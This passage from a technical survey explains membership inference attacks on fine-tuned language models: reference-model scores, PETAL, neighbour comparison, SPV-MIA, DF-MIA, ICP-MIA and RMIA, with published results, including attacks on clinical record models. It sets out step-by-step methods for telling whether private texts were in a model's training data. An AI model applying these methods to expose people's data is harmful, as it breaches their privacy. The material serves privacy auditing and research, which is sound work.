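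log Λ = [(φ − μ_out)² − (φ − μ_out − d)²] / 2σ² = (d / σ²) × (φ − μ_out − d/2)

If d and σ² are also the same for every text, only φ − μ_out varies between texts. The reference score is φ − φ_R, where φ_R is the log-likelihood under the reference. The rankings therefore match if the reference gives each text the average score of the models trained without that text. In the offline version of LiRA, d can vary without affecting the match because there is no "with" curve.

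A pretrained reference does not give that average score, because the "without" models have trained on other texts of the same kind and it has not. The difference shows up when the score is split in two:

φ − φ_R = (φ − μ_out) + (μ_out − φ_R)

The first bracket contains the effect of membership, along with chance variation between training runs. The second is the domain-adaptation gain. If this gain were the same for every text, it would not change the ranking and the attacker would only have to raise the threshold, but it varies. A non-member text made up of the agency's favourite phrases might gain 0.5 per token from domain adaptation alone, while an unusual member gains 0.2 from domain adaptation and 0.2 from memorisation, so the non-member scores higher.

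The other assumptions are also false in general, since both d and the spread differ from one example to the next. Ignoring these differences did little harm on text, though. On WikiText-103, Carlini and colleagues found about four-fifths as many members by subtracting the average of the "without" models as they did with full LiRA. That comparison used models trained on the same kind of text as the target, so it doesn't include the error that a pretrained reference adds. That error is probably larger, because most of a member's gain in Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiment was domain adaptation.

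### Comparing models to find memorised text

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* introduced the comparison of two language models to detect memorisation, using it to filter out false positives among low-perplexity samples. According to the paper, the second model would ideally be trained on separate data, because two models trained on different data are unlikely to memorise the same rare passage.

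Carlini and his co-authors did not have such a model, so they compared the largest GPT-2 with the 117-million and 345-million-parameter versions, which were trained on the same data. They reasoned that a smaller model has less capacity, so it may not have memorised a rare passage that the large one has. *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024) describes the score as the ratio of the two models' log-perplexities, which is the ratio of their losses. Carlini and his co-authors also tried references that are not language models. For one of these, they compared GPT-2's perplexity with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text a lot.

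A smaller model from the same family is a weaker reference than a model that has never seen the text. If the smaller model has memorised the passage too, comparing the two hides the target model's memorisation.

### The ClinicalBERT study

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues used model comparison to test whether records were in a model's private training data. They attacked ClinicalBERT, which Lehman and colleagues had trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of about 1.25 million hospital records from 46,520 patients. Earlier studies had used only the target model's loss, and several had concluded that models of this type leak little.

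Their reference was PubMed-BERT, a model trained on about four billion words of biomedical text from the PubMed database. This training covered the subject of the hospital's notes but not the notes themselves. ClinicalBERT had started from a different model.

ClinicalBERT is a masked language model. It learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, so it doesn't give each token a probability based only on the tokens before it. Multiplying its outputs together would not give the probability of the text. Mireshghallah and colleagues got round this by treating the model as an energy-based model. They assign each text an energy, which is low for plausible texts, and define its probability as

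p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible text, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it. In the reference score, however, it does no harm:

S(x) = E_R(x) − E_T(x) + (log Z_R − log Z_T)

The bracket contains one number for each model and doesn't depend on the text. It shifts every score by the same amount, so the attacker can drop it, adjust the threshold to compensate, and score the text with only the two energies.

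To calculate an energy, the attacker hides 15% of the tokens, adds up the negative log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden ones, and averages over the possible choices of which tokens to hide. A text of 40 tokens has about 3.8 million ways to hide six, so Mireshghallah and colleagues averaged over ten random choices. Hiding one token at a time raised the AUC slightly, from 0.900 to 0.916.

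The test set had 4,072 passages from the training notes and 4,072 from held-out notes in the same hospital collection. The table gives the main results, with shorter passages of 10 to 20 tokens in the last row.

| Measure | Loss attack | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, short passages | 0.516 | 0.830 |

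The loss attack barely beats guessing at either false positive rate. The reference score identifies most members at both rates and works even on short passages, where the loss attack is close to chance. Mireshghallah and colleagues trained no models for this, and computing all the likelihoods took 18 hours on one graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

These figures are much higher than the AUCs of about 0.7 that Chen and colleagues got by subtracting losses on Pythia. ClinicalBERT was trained for 400,000 steps on the hospital notes, while the Pythia model was trained for three passes over its texts. The type of model and the reference also differed. The ClinicalBERT results therefore poorly predict the results for a lightly fine-tuned model.

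A variant of ClinicalBERT shows how the reference model corrects for difficulty. Lehman and colleagues had trained it on the same notes with the patient's name added to the start of each passage. Names are hard to predict, so the average loss on members rose from 1.61 to 2.14, and the loss attack's AUC fell from 0.662 to 0.561. The reference score's AUC rose from 0.900 to 0.960, because the names were much less likely under PubMed-BERT than under the target. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the non-members had no names attached. A target that had only learned to expect a name at the start would also have widened the gap between members and non-members.

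Mireshghallah and colleagues also looked for features that exposed passages had in common. Among those they tried, the number of punctuation marks and other symbols was the best single predictor of exposure. A simple classifier using only this count picked out 47.5% of the exposed passages in a test sample, and 69.2% of the passages it picked were exposed. Neither length nor the number of digits predicted exposure by itself.

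### The base model becomes the reference

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, extended the test to fine-tuned models that predict the next token. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 passes over each of three datasets: Wikipedia text, the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of English sentences) and 7,180 emails from the energy company Enron. The reference was the same GPT-2 model before fine-tuning. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged at most 10% of the held-out texts.

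They measured memorisation under different ways of fine-tuning by the share of members the attack found. This share depended strongly on which weights they trained. They warn that a low share doesn't prove low memorisation, since a stronger attack might find more members.

The unmodified base model has since become the usual choice. Chen and colleagues call it the most principled one because it differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Any difference between the two models' scores must come from the fine-tuning, though it may reflect domain adaptation as easily as memorisation. The two models also normally split text into the same tokens, so the attacker can compare them position by position. An unrelated reference may split the text differently, and then the tokens don't line up and per-token averages aren't comparable.

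This shortcut can't be used against a pretrained model itself, which has no earlier version to serve as the reference. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked the pretrained Pythia-6.9B with GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, as the reference. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, this attack had an AUC of 0.50, while the loss attack, which uses no reference, reached 0.64. The likelihood ratio between two unrelated models also depends on how their training data and size differ, and here those differences seem to have hidden the membership signal.

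### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the target's log-probabilities, the identity of the base model the owner started from, and query access to that base model. The plain reference score needs only the total log-probability of the text, but the token-level attack that Chen and colleagues propose needs each token's log-probability.

The model's owner, or an auditor working for the owner, has both the fine-tuned model and the base model. The base model is usually public, but outsiders can run the test only if the owner publishes the fine-tuned weights or runs a server that returns log-probabilities for the prompt.

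Customers of commercial chat services often can't get the probabilities they need to score a text. He et al. reported in early 2025 that many such services returned only text, and that others gave probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. Such a short list isn't enough, because the text's actual tokens may not be on it. The boiler complaint has a loss of 5.2, so its typical token has a probability of about 0.6%. Tokens are most often missing from the list in the texts that most need a reference.

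### Attacks that see only the generated text

Label-only attacks use only the model's replies. PETAL, a method by He and colleagues, estimates the probabilities from the words the model outputs. For example, if the text reads "We all love" and the model continues "We all" with "like", it probably gave "love" a fairly high probability, and probably a lower one if it continues with "hate".

For each text, PETAL works as follows:

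1. The attacker picks an open model as a surrogate, such as GPT-2 XL. The attacker feeds it the text's first token, then the first two, and so on, and notes the next token it generates each time.
2. At each position, the attacker measures how similar in meaning the generated token is to the actual one, using a separate model that turns words into vectors. The attacker also records the surrogate's log-probability for the actual token.
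3. The attacker fits a straight line that predicts log-probability from similarity.
4. The attacker feeds the same openings to the target, measures the similarities, and uses the line to convert them into estimated log-probabilities. A low estimated perplexity counts as evidence of membership.

Only the first generated token is useful at each step, because if the model keeps writing, one wrong word changes the rest of the sentence and makes the comparison useless. A text of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 queries to the target model. Halving the queries lowered the AUC on pretrained Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 0.61.

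The line transfers from the surrogate to the target because similarity and probability are related in much the same way across models. The line's slope was between 3.47 and 3.83 for four models with different designs and training data.

PETAL estimates the loss and makes no correction for difficulty. In fact, the surrogate's view of the text enters the estimate directly. A least-squares line passes through the averages of its data, and PETAL's algorithm fits a new line to each text. The estimated average log-probability therefore works out as

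surrogate's average log-probability + slope × (target's average similarity − surrogate's average similarity)

The first term measures how difficult the text is for the surrogate, so a text that is easy for any model is more likely to be flagged as a member. Only the second term depends on the target, and it resembles a reference score with similarity in place of probability. He et al. note that difficulty corrections could be added to PETAL directly, but they left them out of their main experiments to show that an attacker does not need probabilities.

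PETAL was tested on two fine-tuned models that other developers had published. One was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on medical conversations, and the other was an OPT model with 350 million weights, fine-tuned on history texts.

| Attack | AUC, Llama | TPR at 1% FPR, Llama | AUC, OPT | TPR at 1% FPR, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack (needs probabilities) | 0.86 | 19.2% | 0.75 | 7.8% |
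| PETAL (text only) | 0.87 | 20.7% | 0.74 | 8.9% |
| Best older label-only attack | 0.65 | 13.0% | 0.50 | 1.8% |

PETAL matches the loss attack on both models. The older label-only attacks, which alter the opening of a text and check how much the continuation changes, do much worse. But the loss attack is unusually strong here, with AUCs far higher than in Chen and colleagues' tests, so these two models had probably overfitted, or their members and non-members differed in some other way. He and colleagues did not run the reference score on either model, so the results don't show how much worse an attacker does with neither probabilities nor a base model.

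*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes a second label-only attack on fine-tuned models, a variant of in-context probing that also replaces log-likelihood with similarity in meaning. Both attacks weaken the case for hiding probabilities as a defence. As He and colleagues point out, MemGuard does not stop PETAL either, because it adds noise to a model's published probabilities without changing its top choice, which is all PETAL uses.

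## What makes a good reference model

With a pretrained reference model, the score still includes the likelihood that the fine-tuned model gained by adapting to the domain. The attacker can cancel most of this gain by using an oracle reference, which is the same base model fine-tuned on other texts from the owner's source.

### How much a better reference could help

With a pretrained reference model, a member's score is the sum of the effect of membership and the domain-adaptation gain. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment by Chen and colleagues, the average member scored 0.393 per token, of which 0.331 came from domain adaptation and only 0.062 from membership.

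The gain varies between texts, and the published AUC gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width s (the standard deviation), with their centres a distance m apart. Then

AUC = Φ(m / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Subtracting the losses gave an AUC of 0.692 on these texts, so s is about 1.4 times m, or 0.09 per token. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 widths above the non-members' average, at about 0.53. The average member scores only 0.39, and about 5% of members would pass. Chen and colleagues measured 4.5%, so the simple model fits well.

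An oracle reference would lower the non-members' average score to about 0 and the members' to about 0.06. The gap between them would stay the same, so the attack improves only if the scores become less spread out. The table shows what the bell-curve model predicts as the spread shrinks.

| Spread of scores (s) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the gap | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| 2 times the gap | 0.64 | 3.4% |
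| Equal to the gap | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| Half the gap | 0.92 | 37% |

Halving the spread adds one or two points to the TPR when the spread is wide and 28 points when it is narrow. A slightly better reference should therefore help very little, and a nearly perfect one should help a lot.

### Base, near-domain and oracle references

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 separately on 60,000 news summaries from AG News, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia extracts. They kept the same number of texts from each source as non-members and trained the oracle reference models on a further set from each source.

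For news and tweets, they also trained near-domain references to simulate an attacker who can find similar data but not the same data. They trained the news references on AG News categories that were not in the target's training data, or on NewsCatcher, a separate collection on much the same subjects. The tweet references used 20,000 tweets collected for research on depression, or 25,000 tweets labelled for offensive language. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with the AUC in parentheses.

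| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 3.50% (0.64) | 2.08% (0.60) | 1.06% (0.52) |
| Pretrained reference | 4.24% (0.76) | 5.66% (0.75) | 1.21% (0.54) |
| Near-domain references | 4.91% (0.78), 4.76% (0.75) | 6.49% (0.81), 6.61% (0.77) | not tested |
| Oracle reference | 18.90% (0.94) | 13.90% (0.89) | 11.70% (0.90) |

A reference model trained on near-domain data found less than one extra member in a hundred, while the oracle reference found more than four times as many members on news as the pretrained one. On Wikipedia, the attack did barely better than chance with the pretrained reference, even though the oracle reference revealed that the same target leaked badly. An owner who audits a model with only the pretrained reference could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

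The comparison favors the trained references. Mattern and colleagues trained each for several epochs and kept the version that gave the best attack, which an outside attacker could not do without knowing the members. The oracle's lead on news also disappeared at an FPR of 0.01%, where attacks using the oracle and the pretrained reference each found 0.16% of members. With 60,000 non-members, that rate allows only six false positives, so a few unusual texts can decide the result.

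Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 56.8 to 30.0 on held-out news and from 200.3 to 84.7 on held-out tweets. The domain-adaptation gain in loss per token was 0.64 on news and 0.86 on tweets, about two to two and a half times the gain in the Pythia experiment.

Mattern and colleagues then trained references on the oracle data for different lengths of time and measured each one's perplexity on the target's non-members. The attack worked best when the reference's perplexity was about the same as the target's, and its success rose substantially only when the two were very close. The bell-curve model predicts this pattern if the leftover spread shrinks along with the difference in perplexity.

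An attacker can check a reference model before relying on it by collecting texts from the fine-tuning domain that the owner cannot have used, such as recent ones, and comparing the two models' average loss on them. If the target's loss is much lower, the reference is missing most of the domain adaptation. Similar averages are a good sign but no guarantee, since the reference's loss may still be too low on some texts and too high on others.

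The choice of reference mattered less in the attack on ClinicalBERT. When Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced PubMed-BERT with the standard BERT model, trained on general text, the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.883, and the TPR at an FPR of 10% fell from 79.2% to 71.5%. For a larger ClinicalBERT with longer training, the TPR fell by almost as much, from 79.3% to 72.6%. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that a reference from another domain is worse at separating difficult clinical passages from easy ones. Neither reference was an oracle, but both did far better than the loss attack, which had a TPR of 15.6%. ClinicalBERT's long training on the notes probably made the effect of membership large compared with the spread, so a better reference helped less.

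### Comparing a text with its neighbours

Mattern and colleagues argue that attackers seldom have data from the right distribution, especially in fields such as medicine, where privacy matters most. Their own solution needs no reference model. The attacker makes near-copies of the text, called neighbours, and scores them all under the target:

1. The attacker gives the text to BERT, which suggests replacements for each word. BERT sees the original word only in blurred form, because the attacker randomly switches off 70% of the numbers that represent it. If BERT saw a blank instead, it might replace "delicious" with "cold" in a sentence about soup, which changes the meaning.
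2. The attacker ranks the replacements by BERT's probability for each, rescaled to leave out the probability of the original word.
3. The attacker keeps the 100 best neighbours, each of which differs from the text by one word.
4. The attacker subtracts the text's loss from the neighbours' average loss. A large difference suggests membership.

The owner is unlikely to have trained on the neighbours, so their loss estimates what the text's loss would have been if it had not been in the training data. The target's adaptation to the domain lowers the loss on both the text and its neighbours, so most of that effect cancels when the losses are compared. For each text, the attack requires running BERT to generate the neighbours and then scoring the text and its 100 neighbours under the target.

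At an FPR of 1%, the neighbourhood attack found 8.29% of members on news, 7.35% on tweets and 2.32% on Wikipedia. That is better than the pretrained and near-domain references on all three, but well below the oracle. The attack depends on having many neighbours. With only five, its TPR on news was 2.98%, lower than the loss attack's. Changing two words instead of one cut the TPR on news from 8.29% to 4.09%, presumably because the neighbours were no longer similar enough to the original text.

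Comparing a text with its neighbours assumes that a model trained on neither would assign them the same likelihood. This assumption is weak because a writer's own word often fits better than any replacement. The size of the difference varies from text to text, so the neighbours add their own noise.

The pretrained reference did better in later comparisons. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested both attacks on four models with up to 7 billion weights. The pretrained reference's average AUC was 0.648 on AG News, against 0.603 for the neighbour attack, and 0.699 on Wikipedia, against 0.627.

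### Training a reference on the target's own output

Fu and colleagues' attack, SPV-MIA, trains its reference model on text generated by the target model. A model fine-tuned on private texts generates similar texts, so its output can stand in for the oracle data.

1. The attacker takes short passages from a public dataset in the same field and uses them as prompts.
2. The attacker collects the target's continuations.
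3. The attacker fine-tunes the base model on these continuations to make the reference model.

This requires access to the target's probabilities and permission to fine-tune the base model. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and some commercial providers sell fine-tuning as a service.

SPV-MIA also changes the score. The attacker hides 20% of the text's tokens and has another language model, T5, fill the gaps. The attacker then makes a mirror image of each paraphrase by choosing tokens that lie on the opposite side of the original tokens in the space of word vectors. With N such pairs, the attacker calculates

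v(x) = p(x) − (1/2N) × Σ [p(xₙ⁺) + p(xₙ⁻)]

The quantity v is how much higher the text's probability is than the average for its paraphrases. Fu and colleagues expect a memorised text to sit on a small peak of probability, so they derive v from the second derivative, which is strongly negative at a peak. The final score is v under the target model minus v under the reference model, so it combines the neighbour attack with a reference model.

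Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with LoRA for up to ten epochs and stopped early to avoid overfitting. The table gives the average AUC over the four models, with the TPR at an FPR of 1% in parentheses. XSum is a set of news articles with short summaries.

| Attack | Wikipedia | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reference | 0.699 (11.4%) | 0.648 (8.6%) | 0.747 (11.4%) |
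| Near-domain reference | 0.744 (15.1%) | 0.707 (10.9%) | 0.797 (15.8%) |
| SPV-MIA | 0.938 (61.1%) | 0.909 (38.7%) | 0.924 (40.9%) |

These rows differ in both the reference model and the score. In a separate test on LLaMA, Fu and colleagues changed only the data used to train the reference. A reference trained on data generated by the target did almost as well as one trained on data from the true distribution, while one trained on irrelevant data did much worse.

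The attack also worked with fewer queries and less suitable prompts. A thousand queries to the target worked about as well as 10,000, unrelated prompts lowered the AUC by at most 3.6%, and prompts of eight tokens still gave an AUC of about 0.9.

Other researchers have not reproduced this lead consistently. When Chen and colleagues ran SPV-MIA against Pythia-2.8B, its AUC was 0.695 on their Khan Academy texts, 0.760 on Stanford and 0.763 on Stories. Dividing the target model's loss by the base model's gave a slightly higher AUC on all three. Chen and colleagues used a different training recipe, full fine-tuning for three epochs, but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

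A possible weakness of the method is that members the target has memorised well enough to repeat may appear in the generated data. The reference would then learn them too, which would lower their scores and make the texts that leak most the hardest to detect.

### Training a reference on the texts under test

*DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu et al., 2025) uses data the attacker already has, the texts whose membership is in question. Some of these texts are non-members, and a reference model trained on them will give them a low loss.

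Unlike an ordinary reference, a base model that the attacker fine-tunes on all the candidates has been trained on every text being tested, while the target has been trained on only the members. A non-member therefore has a lower loss under the reference than under the target, and its score is negative. A member has a similar loss under both, and its score is close to zero. The attack uses the reference's memorisation of non-members as well as the target's memorisation of members.

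Members in the pool weaken the attack, because training on them also lowers their scores. Huang and colleagues therefore try to make the reference learn mostly from non-members:

1. The attacker runs a simpler attack, by default the neighbour attack, on every text.
2. The attacker converts the results into weights that add up to 1, with higher weights for texts that look like non-members.
3. The attacker copies each text in proportion to its weight until the training set has about 30,000 texts. The unweighted pool had 2,000.
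4. The attacker changes some words in the half of the data with the highest weights, replacing "British scientists", for example, with "American scientists". Some members with high losses will have received high weights by mistake, and this makes it harder for the reference to memorise them.
5. The attacker fine-tunes the base model on the result and calculates the reference score as usual.

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. On AG News, DF-MIA had an AUC of 0.836 to 0.884, compared with 0.767 to 0.821 for a near-domain reference and 0.746 to 0.786 for the pretrained one. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR was 7.4% to 10.2%, compared with at most 4.6% for the near-domain reference. On XSum, its TPR at the same FPR was 20.6% to 26.9%, compared with 9.1% to 11.3% for the near-domain reference.

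The copying mattered most for the TPR. For the smallest model on AG News, leaving out the copying lowered the TPR from 9.8% to 2.7%, while leaving out the word changes lowered it only to 9.6%. The word changes mattered more for the AUC, which fell from 0.879 to 0.844 without them.

The method is called distribution-free because the attacker doesn't have to find a dataset that resembles the private one. In the tests, however, the non-members in the pool came from the same collection as the members, so the reference model still learned from the members' distribution. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* criticises this as a strong assumption that may bias the evaluation.

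An attacker with a single suspicious letter, or with a pool made up mostly of members, would gain much less. Every new batch of candidates requires another round of fine-tuning, and a text's score depends on the other texts in its batch. Known non-members used to set the threshold must go through the same training, because otherwise they would score higher than non-members in the pool and make the threshold too strict.

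### Probing the target in context

ICP-MIA, the attack proposed in the same critique, does not require training a reference model. It relies on diminishing returns in training, since a model that has already learned a text gains little from further training on it.

Its designers checked this on a Llama model with 3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned for two epochs on HealthcareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers. They then trained it briefly on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The average loss fell by 0.368 on non-members but only 0.125 on members.

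An outside attacker cannot continue the target's training, but language models also adapt to examples in their prompts. ICP-MIA uses this as an imitation of one more training step. The attacker scores the answer to a question twice, once normally and once after a related example, called a probe:

probe score = log-likelihood without the probe − log-likelihood with the probe

If the probe makes the answer much more likely, the score is strongly negative and the text is probably a non-member. A score near zero suggests a member. The attacker tries several probes and keeps the lowest score, which comes from the probe that raised the answer's likelihood most. In a check on 160 examples, the change caused by a probe had a rank correlation of 0.547 with the effect of a real training step, so a probe only approximates a training step.

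The attacker can find probes by searching a public dataset for similar questions and answers, or make them from the text itself by hiding some words of the answer or asking another language model to write alternative answers. Hiding between 30% and 70% of the words worked best. If less is hidden, the probe reveals the answer and helps members and non-members alike, and if more is hidden it helps neither.

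The attack uses five probes by default for altered copies and ten for public examples, so it takes six or eleven scorings per text. Results improved up to about 20 probes and then levelled off. Writing alternative answers also requires running another model, and some of the models tested had over 70 billion weights.

The table compares ICP-MIA with reference-based attacks on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights. MedInstruct contains medical instructions and CNN-DM contains news articles with summaries. Each cell gives the AUC, with the TPR at an FPR of 1% in parentheses. Here SPV-MIA uses a reference model trained on held-out data from the true distribution instead of on the target model's output.

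| Attack | HealthcareMagic | MedInstruct | CNN-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.770 (4.2%) | 0.907 (26.6%) | 0.929 (8.8%) |
| Neighbour attack | 0.669 (3.2%) | 0.556 (0.8%) | 0.661 (1.2%) |
| Pretrained reference | 0.796 (1.8%) | 0.885 (7.8%) | 0.925 (35.4%) |
| Oracle reference | 0.870 (1.2%) | 0.902 (16.6%) | 0.971 (38.8%) |
| SPV-MIA, oracle data | 0.781 (3.4%) | 0.946 (48.6%) | 0.974 (60.2%) |
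| ICP-MIA, public examples | 0.827 (8.4%) | 0.838 (4.4%) | 0.890 (2.0%) |
| ICP-MIA, altered copies | 0.942 (17.2%) | 0.959 (32.6%) | 0.965 (51.8%) |

With altered copies, ICP-MIA beats the oracle reference in five of the six comparisons without training any model. Even an oracle reference doesn't guarantee good detection at a low FPR. On HealthcareMagic, it raised the AUC from 0.796 to 0.870, but at an FPR of 1% it found only 1.2% of members, about as many as random guessing. Even with the right training data, a single reference can leave a few non-members with very high scores, which determine how many members the attack finds at strict thresholds.

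ICP-MIA depends on how well the target learns from its prompt. On Pythia-2.8B, which is not instruction-tuned, it found 14.4% of the CNN-DM members, compared with 39.0% for the oracle reference and 53.1% for SPV-MIA.

When the probes come from public data, the choice of data matters as much as it does for training a reference model. In attacks on a base (not instruction-tuned) Llama model fine-tuned on HealthcareMagic, probes from another medical question-and-answer set gave an AUC of 0.873 and a TPR of 18.8%, while probes from a set of questions about fictitious authors gave 0.743 and 2.0%.

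### When the base model is unknown

The pretrained reference and the methods that fine-tune a reference all start from the target's base model. If the owner hasn't named it, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess adds a third part to the score:

log p_T(x) − log p_W(x) = reference score with the true base + [log p_R(x) − log p_W(x)]

Here p_W is the probability under the wrong model. The bracket measures how two pretrained models differ on the text, and this difference does not depend on the fine-tuning set.

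Chen and colleagues tested four wrong references against a copy of Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on the Khan Academy texts. Three were Pythia models of other sizes, and the fourth was GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model with a different design. The table gives the results when the score is the target's loss divided by the reference's.

| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (the true base) | 0.703 | 3.7% |
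| Pythia-6.9B | 0.695 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.692 | 3.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.685 | 3.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.656 | 2.9% |
| None (loss attack) | 0.568 | 1.7% |

Guessing the wrong base model weakened the attack only a little. Even with the smallest Pythia model as the reference, the attack kept about two-thirds of its improvement in AUC over the loss attack. One reason may be that the uneven domain-adaptation gain already made the scores noisy, so the extra noise from using a similar base model made little difference.

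Chen and colleagues' own attack, which compares the two models over short windows of tokens, was more sensitive to the choice of reference model. Its AUC fell from 0.837 with the true base model to between 0.673 and 0.774 with other models. With GPT-J as the reference, it did slightly worse than the plain loss ratio. They attribute this to differences in design and in how the two models split text into tokens.

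These substitutes were easy cases because the Pythia models and GPT-J were all trained on the same public corpus, the Pile. A reference with a very different training history could do much worse. GPT-2 XL was useless as a reference for the pretrained Pythia-6.9B in He and colleagues' test, although that target had no fine-tuning for the comparison to detect. The Khan Academy texts are also synthetic and in plain English, and a base model that had seen little of the owner's language or subject would probably be a worse substitute.

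## Using several reference models

A single reference model gives the attacker one estimate of how likely a text would be if it were not in the fine-tuning data, but no measure of that estimate's error. The attacker can get several estimates by fine-tuning copies of the base model, each on a different sample of similar texts. The spread of these estimates shows how much a non-member's score varies by chance. Extra copies of the pretrained model without this fine-tuning would not help, because they would all give the same estimate.

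### What each extra reference adds

Suppose someone attacking the letting agency's model has fine-tuned five reference models on other agencies' letters. The attacker wants to test whether the agency's fine-tuning data included a complaint about a dripping tap, and whether it included a list of meter readings. The numbers are invented log-likelihoods per token.

| Text | Under the five references | Mean | Standard deviation | Under the target | Target minus mean |
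|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap complaint | −2.9, −3.0, −3.0, −3.1, −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.07 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| Meter readings | −2.4, −3.3, −3.0, −3.6, −2.7 | −3.0 | 0.47 | −2.7 | 0.3 |

Both texts score 0.3 against the average reference. For the tap complaint, that is more than four standard deviations above the mean, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For the meter readings, it is only 0.6 of a standard deviation above, which a non-member would reach more than a quarter of the time. With only one of the five references, the attacker would have measured a score between 0.2 and 0.4 for the complaint and between −0.3 and 0.9 for the meter readings, and could not have known which score to trust.

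Averaging over references also makes the score itself less noisy. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs, a non-member's score against the average of K references has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 + 1/K)

This is 1.41σ with one reference, 1.22σ with two and 1.05σ with ten. It never falls below σ, because the target also comes from a single random training run.

Estimating σ for each text takes many more models. An estimate from ten references is typically off by about a quarter, and one from 100 references by about 7%. These errors matter most at low FPRs. If the attacker treats the complaint's estimated standard deviation of 0.07 as exact, a Gaussian gives a non-member a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring so high. Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimates from five numbers, gives about 1 in 110.

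### Borrowing the spread from other texts

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack for people who can afford only one or two references. In RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, the attacker compares the text x with many other texts from the same distribution, called the population. For each population text z, the attacker weighs two possibilities: that x was in the training set, or that z was there in its place. The likelihood ratio is

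LR(x, z) = Pr(θ | x) / Pr(θ | z)

Here Pr(θ | x) is the probability that training on x, along with otherwise random data, produces the target model θ. Nobody can compute this directly, but Bayes' rule turns the ratio into quantities the attacker can measure:

LR(x, z) = [p(x | θ) / p(x)] ÷ [p(z | θ) / p(z)]

p(x | θ) is the probability the target model assigns to x, and p(x) is the average probability the reference models assign to it. The RMIA score of x is the share of population texts z for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a constant of 1 or more.

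The logarithm of LR(x, z) is the reference score of x minus the reference score of z. With γ = 1, the RMIA score of x is therefore the share of population texts whose reference scores are less than or equal to that of x. If a letter has a higher reference score than 988 of 1,000 letters the agency cannot have used, its RMIA score is 0.988. Flagging only texts with RMIA scores above 0.99 gives an FPR of about 1%, so the threshold is easy to choose.

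RMIA works with one or two reference models because it needs only an average for each text. It takes the spread from population texts, which can be scored without any training. But it uses the same spread for every text, so the tap complaint and the meter readings would still get the same RMIA score.

Ideally, p(x) averages over models trained with x and models trained without it. The offline version has only models trained without x, whose average probability is p_out. It estimates the average for models trained with x as a × p_out + (1 − a), where a is a constant between 0 and 1, assuming that training on x would have moved its probability towards 1. This is reasonable for image classifiers, but it could ruin the attack on whole texts, because the probability of a paragraph is practically zero. The term 1 − a would be much larger than p_out, so p(x) would be almost the same for every text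 and the attack would reduce to the loss attack. Setting a = 1 avoids the problem.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested RMIA on images and shopping records but not on text. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as AUC, with the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% in parentheses. Online LiRA trains half of its reference models on the example being tested.

| Reference models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
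|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 (0.48%) | not possible | 0.686 (1.19%) |
| 2 | 0.544 (0.67%) | 0.640 (0.76%) | 0.701 (1.71%) |
| 4 | 0.546 (0.97%) | 0.670 (1.38%) | 0.710 (2.91%) |
| 127 (254 for online LiRA) | 0.552 (1.37%) | 0.720 (3.39%) | 0.717 (4.18%) |

RMIA reaches almost the same AUC with one reference model as with 127, but its TPR is more than three times as high with 127. Online LiRA needs hundreds of models to match RMIA's AUC. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code for offline LiRA but got much lower figures than Carlini and colleagues published. They cite two earlier papers that found the same discrepancy, one of them co-written by Shokri.

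RMIA's comparison with population texts can't improve its ranking, although "Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks" credits much of RMIA's advantage to it. For a single target model, a text with a higher ratio p(x | θ) / p(x) passes the comparison with at least as many population texts as a text with a lower ratio, so RMIA ranks texts in the same order as the ratio alone, apart from ties. The advantage over LiRA with one reference model must therefore come from how RMIA computes the ratio. A small population makes the ranking worse because it creates ties. With 25 population images the AUC was 0.587, compared with 0.683 for 2,500 and 0.692 for 25,000.

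### Keeping the token losses apart

On text, attackers also have to decide what to measure under each model. The multivariate version of LiRA by Rossi and colleagues keeps the loss of every token separate. When members and non-members share one covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio simplifies to

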